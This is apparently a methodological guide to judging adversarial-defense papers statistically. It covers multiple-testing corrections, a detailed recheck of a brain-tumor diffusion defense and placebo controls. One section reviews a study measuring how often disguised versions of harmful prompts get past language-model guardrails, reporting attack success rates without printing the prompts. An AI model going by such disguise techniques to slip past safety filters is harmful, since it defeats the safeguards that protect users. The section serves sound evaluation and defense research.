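Each additional attack, budget or data set tested is another opportunity for a false positive. If a defense does nothing and a team runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Whether the team should correct for the number of tests depends on what it wants to claim.

Suppose a paper tests a defense on five data sets and will claim success if the gain is significant on any of them. A single false positive would then produce a false claim, so a correction is necessary. Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold.

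| Data set (invented) | p-value | Threshold | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | Yes |
| B | 0.012 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| C | 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Yes |
| D | 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.0250 | No |
| E | 0.200 | not reached | No |

Without a correction, data set D would also count as a success. The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.01 and would accept only data set A. Holm's procedure accepts more data sets and still keeps the chance of even one false claim at or below 5%. That limit holds even when the tests are related, as when a team attacks the same images with several budgets.

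Duong and colleagues applied Holm's correction to their secondary comparisons. In one of them, 144 images were classified correctly only by the quantum version and 108 only by the other model. McNemar's test gave p = 0.03, which rose to 0.14 after correction. They left their main comparison uncorrected because they had designated it as primary.

A team doesn't need to correct for multiple tests if its claim requires every test to succeed. Suppose it will claim that its defense helps on all five data sets only if all five gains are significant at the 5% level. If the claim is false, the defense fails to help on at least one data set, and the team can make the claim only if the test on that data set gives a false positive. That happens at most 5% of the time, so the chance of a false claim is at most 5%, however many other tests there are.

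Requiring a significant result on every data set raises the chance of missing a real effect. If the defense does help on all five data sets and each test has 80% power, all five tests reach significance only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), assuming the tests are independent. A team that plans to claim a gain on all five needs larger test sets than it would for a single comparison.

A correction also has to include the tests that the paper doesn't report. If the team tries 20 combinations of attack and budget and reports only the best one, readers see one p-value and can't correct it. This hardly matters for a p-value near 10⁻¹⁰², which would still be near 10⁻⁹⁶ after a correction for a million tests. But when a defense beats a rival by only one or two points, the choice of combination may account for the whole gain.

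## What do published claims look like when checked in full?

Readers can check any defense paper for its baseline, sample, significance test, size of gain, attacks, training runs and data. Two 2026 studies, one of brain-tumor classification and one of safety filters for language models, give enough numbers for readers to calculate figures the studies don't state.

### A 59-point gain on 215 brain scans

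Al-kharsan and Rajkó (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Feature Denoising and Using NNMF for Robust Brain Tumor Classification*, propose a defense for a program that sorts MRI images into "tumor" and "normal". The classifier doesn't work on the picture itself. A method called non-negative matrix factorization (NNMF) first learns k = 15 patterns from the training images, chosen so that adding them in the right amounts roughly rebuilds each image:

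$$V\approx WH$$

Each column of V is one image, W holds the patterns, and H holds the amounts. The program reduces a new scan of 128 × 128 pixels to 15 numbers, one for each pattern, and a small neural network classifies the scan from those numbers.

The defense also works on the 15 numbers. It adds random noise to them, at step 41 of a 50-step scale, then passes them through a denoising network trained to recover the original numbers from noisy versions. The classifier receives the network's output.

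On 215 test images, the defense raises accuracy under attack from 0.47% (1 image) to 59.53% (128 images). The paper reports no significance test for the gain, but these totals leave only two possible results for an exact McNemar test. If the defended model also gets the undefended model's one correct image right, the defense gains 127 images and loses none, and the p-value is about 10⁻³⁸. Otherwise it gains 128 and loses 1, and the p-value is about 4 × 10⁻³⁷. In either case, the gain is 59.1 points, with a 95% interval from about 52 to 66.

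That interval is more than twice as wide as the invented team's because the test set is only a sixth as large. Small test sets are common for defenses that use diffusion. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), a paper on purifying images, uses 512 random test images from each data set because running several attacks takes a lot of computation. The brain-scan test set was small because the whole collection has only 2,144 images.

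### A program that always answers "tumor"

The undefended model is a fair baseline in that it has the same design as the defended one without the diffusion step. But it is also the easiest baseline to beat, particularly in a task with two classes. Every successful attack turns a right answer into a wrong one, so a strong attack pushes an undefended model's accuracy far below the 50% expected from random guessing. A defense that can't recognize tumors and only guesses can therefore gain about 50 points.

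Al-kharsan and Rajkó follow good practice by reporting precision, recall and several other measures as well as accuracy. These measures are enough to calculate the number of correct answers in each class. The last row of the table shows results for a program that ignores the scan and always answers "tumor".

| Model | Tumors right (of 118) | Normal scans right (of 97) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
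| Undefended, no attack | 106 | 79 | 86.0% |
| Defended, no attack | 104 | 79 | 85.1% |
| Undefended, under attack | 0 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Defended, under attack | 85 | 43 | 59.5% |
| Always "tumor", with or without an attack | 118 | 0 | 54.9% |

A program that always answers "tumor" gives the same answer under any attack, so its worst-case robust accuracy is also 54.9%. The defended model gets only 10 more scans right. Under attack, it recognizes 43 normal scans that the constant answer gets wrong, but misses 33 tumors that the constant answer gets right. McNemar's statistic is 10²/76, or about 1.3, and p is about 0.25. The gain over the constant answer is 4.7 percentage points, with an interval from −3.3 to 12.6. The defended model's 128 correct answers are very strong evidence of a gain over the undefended model, but not of a gain over the constant answer.

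This comparison does not make the defense worthless, because the constant answer is just as poor when nobody is attacking. The paper also reports the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen tumor scan receives a higher tumor score than a randomly chosen normal one. A constant answer gives 0.5. Under attack, the defended model has 0.75 and the undefended model has less than 0.01, so the defended model retains some ability to distinguish tumor scans from normal ones. It would still be a poor diagnostic tool under this attack, missing 28% of the tumors and raising a false alarm on 56% of the normal scans.

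### What the attacker could change

The attack apparently altered the 15 extracted numbers rather than the scan's pixels. The system under attack consisted of the added noise, the denoiser and the classifier, which all work on those numbers. Separate software extracted the numbers from the scan. The result therefore applies to an attacker who can edit the extracted numbers inside the system.

The budget was ε = 0.10 for each number. Al-kharsan and Rajkó scale the 15 numbers so that their squares add up to 1, which makes a typical value about 1/√15, or 0.26. The attacker could therefore shift each number by nearly 40% of its typical size, which is a substantial change. Converting this budget into a limit on pixels requires running the extraction step. Goodfellow and his co-authors argue from linearity that tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in one pattern. The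 defense may be stronger or weaker against an attacker who alters the scan itself, and only an attack through the whole program would show which.

Al-kharsan and Rajkó ran the attack through the defense, which many weaker evaluations fail to do. Because the noise is random, they averaged predictions over eight draws, close to the ten that Athalye and colleagues used against another randomized defense. The running times are consistent with this, since attacking the defended model took 155 seconds on an ordinary processor and attacking the undefended one took 8 seconds.

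The paper calls the attack AutoAttack, but it used only two of the four components, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and Square Attack. The researchers had a technical reason to omit the DLR loss, which needs a third-highest score that a two-class classifier doesn't have. They could have included FAB, which doesn't have this problem. The two attacks they used are also a weak pair for this defense, because gradient-free attacks such as Square tend to do badly against randomness and Auto-PGD can fail when the gradient is poor.

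According to *AMRM-Pure*, several studies have found that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion-based defenses, and one of them found PGD with averaging over random draws more effective. The brain-scan defense applies its denoiser only once, so its gradients should cause less trouble than those of a multi-step purifier. Doubling the number of draws and attack steps would test this without much compute.

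The 59.5% figure may also be too high because of how the paper combines the attack results. A caption describes the final score as the minimum accuracy across the attacks. If this means the lower of the two attacks' average accuracies, an image misclassified only under the weaker attack still counts as correct.

### One split, one run and no patient names

Al-kharsan and Rajkó report a single training run on one split of the data. Many defenses take so much computation to train that repeating the experiment is difficult, but here the entire experiment, including feature extraction, both trainings and both attacks, takes about 200 seconds on an ordinary processor. Ten complete repetitions would take a little over half an hour and would show whether the 59-point gain is typical of the method or depends on the random choices in one run.

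They chose the noise level, step 41, from "experimental observations", without saying which images these came from. If they compared several levels on the test images, the reported accuracy is biased upward, just as it is when a team picks its best checkpoint on the test set. They avoided this bias when selecting the patterns by calculating all the ranking statistics on only the training images.

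The data came from a public collection without patient identifiers. Al-kharsan and Rajkó kept its original split and acknowledge that slices from one patient may be in both the training and test sets, which could make the results optimistic. They cite a study of this problem by Yagis and colleagues. Without patient identifiers, nobody can calculate a design effect, so the interval of 52 to 66 points is probably too narrow by an unknown amount.

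The paper argues that the evaluation is still fair because every experiment used the same split. But leakage may not help both models equally. The denoiser learns to restore the training scans, so it may restore a test scan better if the training set contains a neighboring slice. It is mildly reassuring that this classifier scores 86% without an attack, while the leaky networks that Yagis and colleagues tested scored 93% or more. Fifteen numbers may hold too little detail to recognize a patient easily.

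The measured loss of accuracy on unattacked scans is small, at two images out of 215, or 0.9 points. If that loss and the gain under attack are both accurate, the defense reduces total errors once attackers alter more than about 1.6% of the scans. But the true loss could be larger. The paper doesn't report how often the two models disagree on unattacked scans. If they disagree on ten, the 95% interval runs from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of nearly 4.

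### The same idea on handwritten digits

*Diffusion-Based Feature Denoising with NNMF for Robust handwritten digit multi-class classification* (Al-kharsan and Rajkó, 2026) applies a similar defense to a ten-class problem. It combines the NNMF features with features from a neural network, then adds noise to the combined set and removes it. Always guessing the same digit would be right only about 10% of the time, so a constant answer is a much weaker baseline here than it was for the brain scans.

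Al-kharsan and Rajkó evaluate the defense with AutoAttack and report that the combined model with diffusion outperforms baseline neural networks. The defended model differs from a plain network in both its features and its denoising step, so a gain could come from either. Measuring the diffusion's contribution requires a baseline that uses the same combined features without the noise and the denoiser. The undefended model in the brain-tumor study is such a baseline, since it classifies the same 15 numbers as the defended one.

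### Refusals credited to a guardrail

The same problem of assigning credit arises with language models. A guardrail is a filter or procedure around a model meant to stop it from answering harmful requests. When a guarded model refuses one, people usually credit the guardrail, even though the model might have refused anyway or reacted to something else in the prompt.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines what share of these refusals is due to a guardrail. Its statistical tests compare text and decoy versions of each harmful prompt, using the same model and guardrail. The ten comparisons cover five models and two ways of disguising the request, with 100 prompts in each comparison. The measure is the attack success rate, so lower is better for the defender.

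In nine of the ten comparisons, the decoy version succeeded less often, by between 24 and 63 percentage points. The paper uses the exact form of McNemar's test, and the largest of the nine p-values is 10⁻⁵, so all nine results would remain significant after correction for ten tests. In the tenth comparison, neither version ever succeeded. McNemar's test depends on discordant pairs, and there were none, so the paper rightly marks the result as saturated rather than as evidence that the decoy has no effect.

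A reader can recover the discordant pairs from the printed numbers. For one model, the success rate fell from 68% to 5%, a difference of 63 prompts, with a p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The only split that fits is 64 prompts on which only the text version succeeded and one on which only the decoy version did, which gives 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁸. A split of 63 to 0 would give 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

These p-values show that the form of the prompt matters, but not why. A decoy could make a model more cautious by itself, or it could change how the guardrail handles the prompt. If a researcher had tested the text version without a guardrail and the decoy version with one, the drop in attacks would have been large and highly significant. The researcher would have attributed all of it to the guardrail, although a large part could have come from the change in the prompt. McNemar's test compares two conditions as wholes, so if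 they differ in more than one way, it can't separate the effects of those differences.

### A placebo for a defense

In medical trials, the control group receives a placebo, a pill that looks like the drug but lacks the active ingredient. Comparing the drug with no pill would also measure the effects of expectation and extra attention. The equivalent for an adversarial defense is a system that repeats every step except the one that is supposed to improve robustness.

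Suppose a team's defense adds noise to each image and then cleans it with a trained denoising network. The team says in its paper that the network learned to remove adversarial perturbations. To test this, the team builds a placebo that adds the same noise but replaces the network with a simple blur. The team runs PGD separately on each system, using the same 1,280 images.

| Comparison (invented) | Accuracies under attack | Only the first right | Only the second right | Gain | 95% interval |
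|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, then full defense | 10%, 50% | 28 | 540 | 40 points | 37.1 to 42.9 |
| Placebo, then full defense | 45%, 50% | 90 | 154 | 5 points | 2.6 to 7.4 |

Both gains are significant, the second with a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁵, but replacing the blur with the trained network adds only 5 of the 40 points. The team can claim that its whole system is more accurate under this attack than no defense, but not that the network accounts for the gain. A user might reasonably prefer the blur, which needs no training.

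A component's contribution depends on what else is in the system. If the trained network raised accuracy from 10% to 20% without any noise, it would contribute 10 points by itself and 5 points when it replaces the blur. Both figures are correct, so the paper should state which comparison it used.

Surprisingly high placebo accuracy may also mean that the attack is too weak. There is little reason to expect noise and a blur to protect almost half of all images against the worst perturbation in the budget. A placebo accuracy of 45% would suggest that the noise is interfering with PGD, and that averaging the gradient over more draws would lower the accuracy of both the placebo and the full defense. The team must attack the placebo as hard as the defense, because unequal attacks would distort the difference between them.

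In the brain-tumor study, Al-kharsan and Rajkó attribute the gain directly to the purification step and not to a more complex architecture. Their baseline removes both the noise and the denoiser, so it cannot show which of them matters. Testing the noise without the denoiser and the denoiser without the noise would separate their effects. A third control could keep both but train the denoiser to predict one scan's numbers from the noisy numbers of another scan chosen at random. This denoiser could learn little more than the average scan, so the classifier would give nearly every patient the same answer. If that answer were "tumor", the control would score about 54.9% under attack, only 10 images below the real defense. Training each new denoiser would take about 8 seconds.
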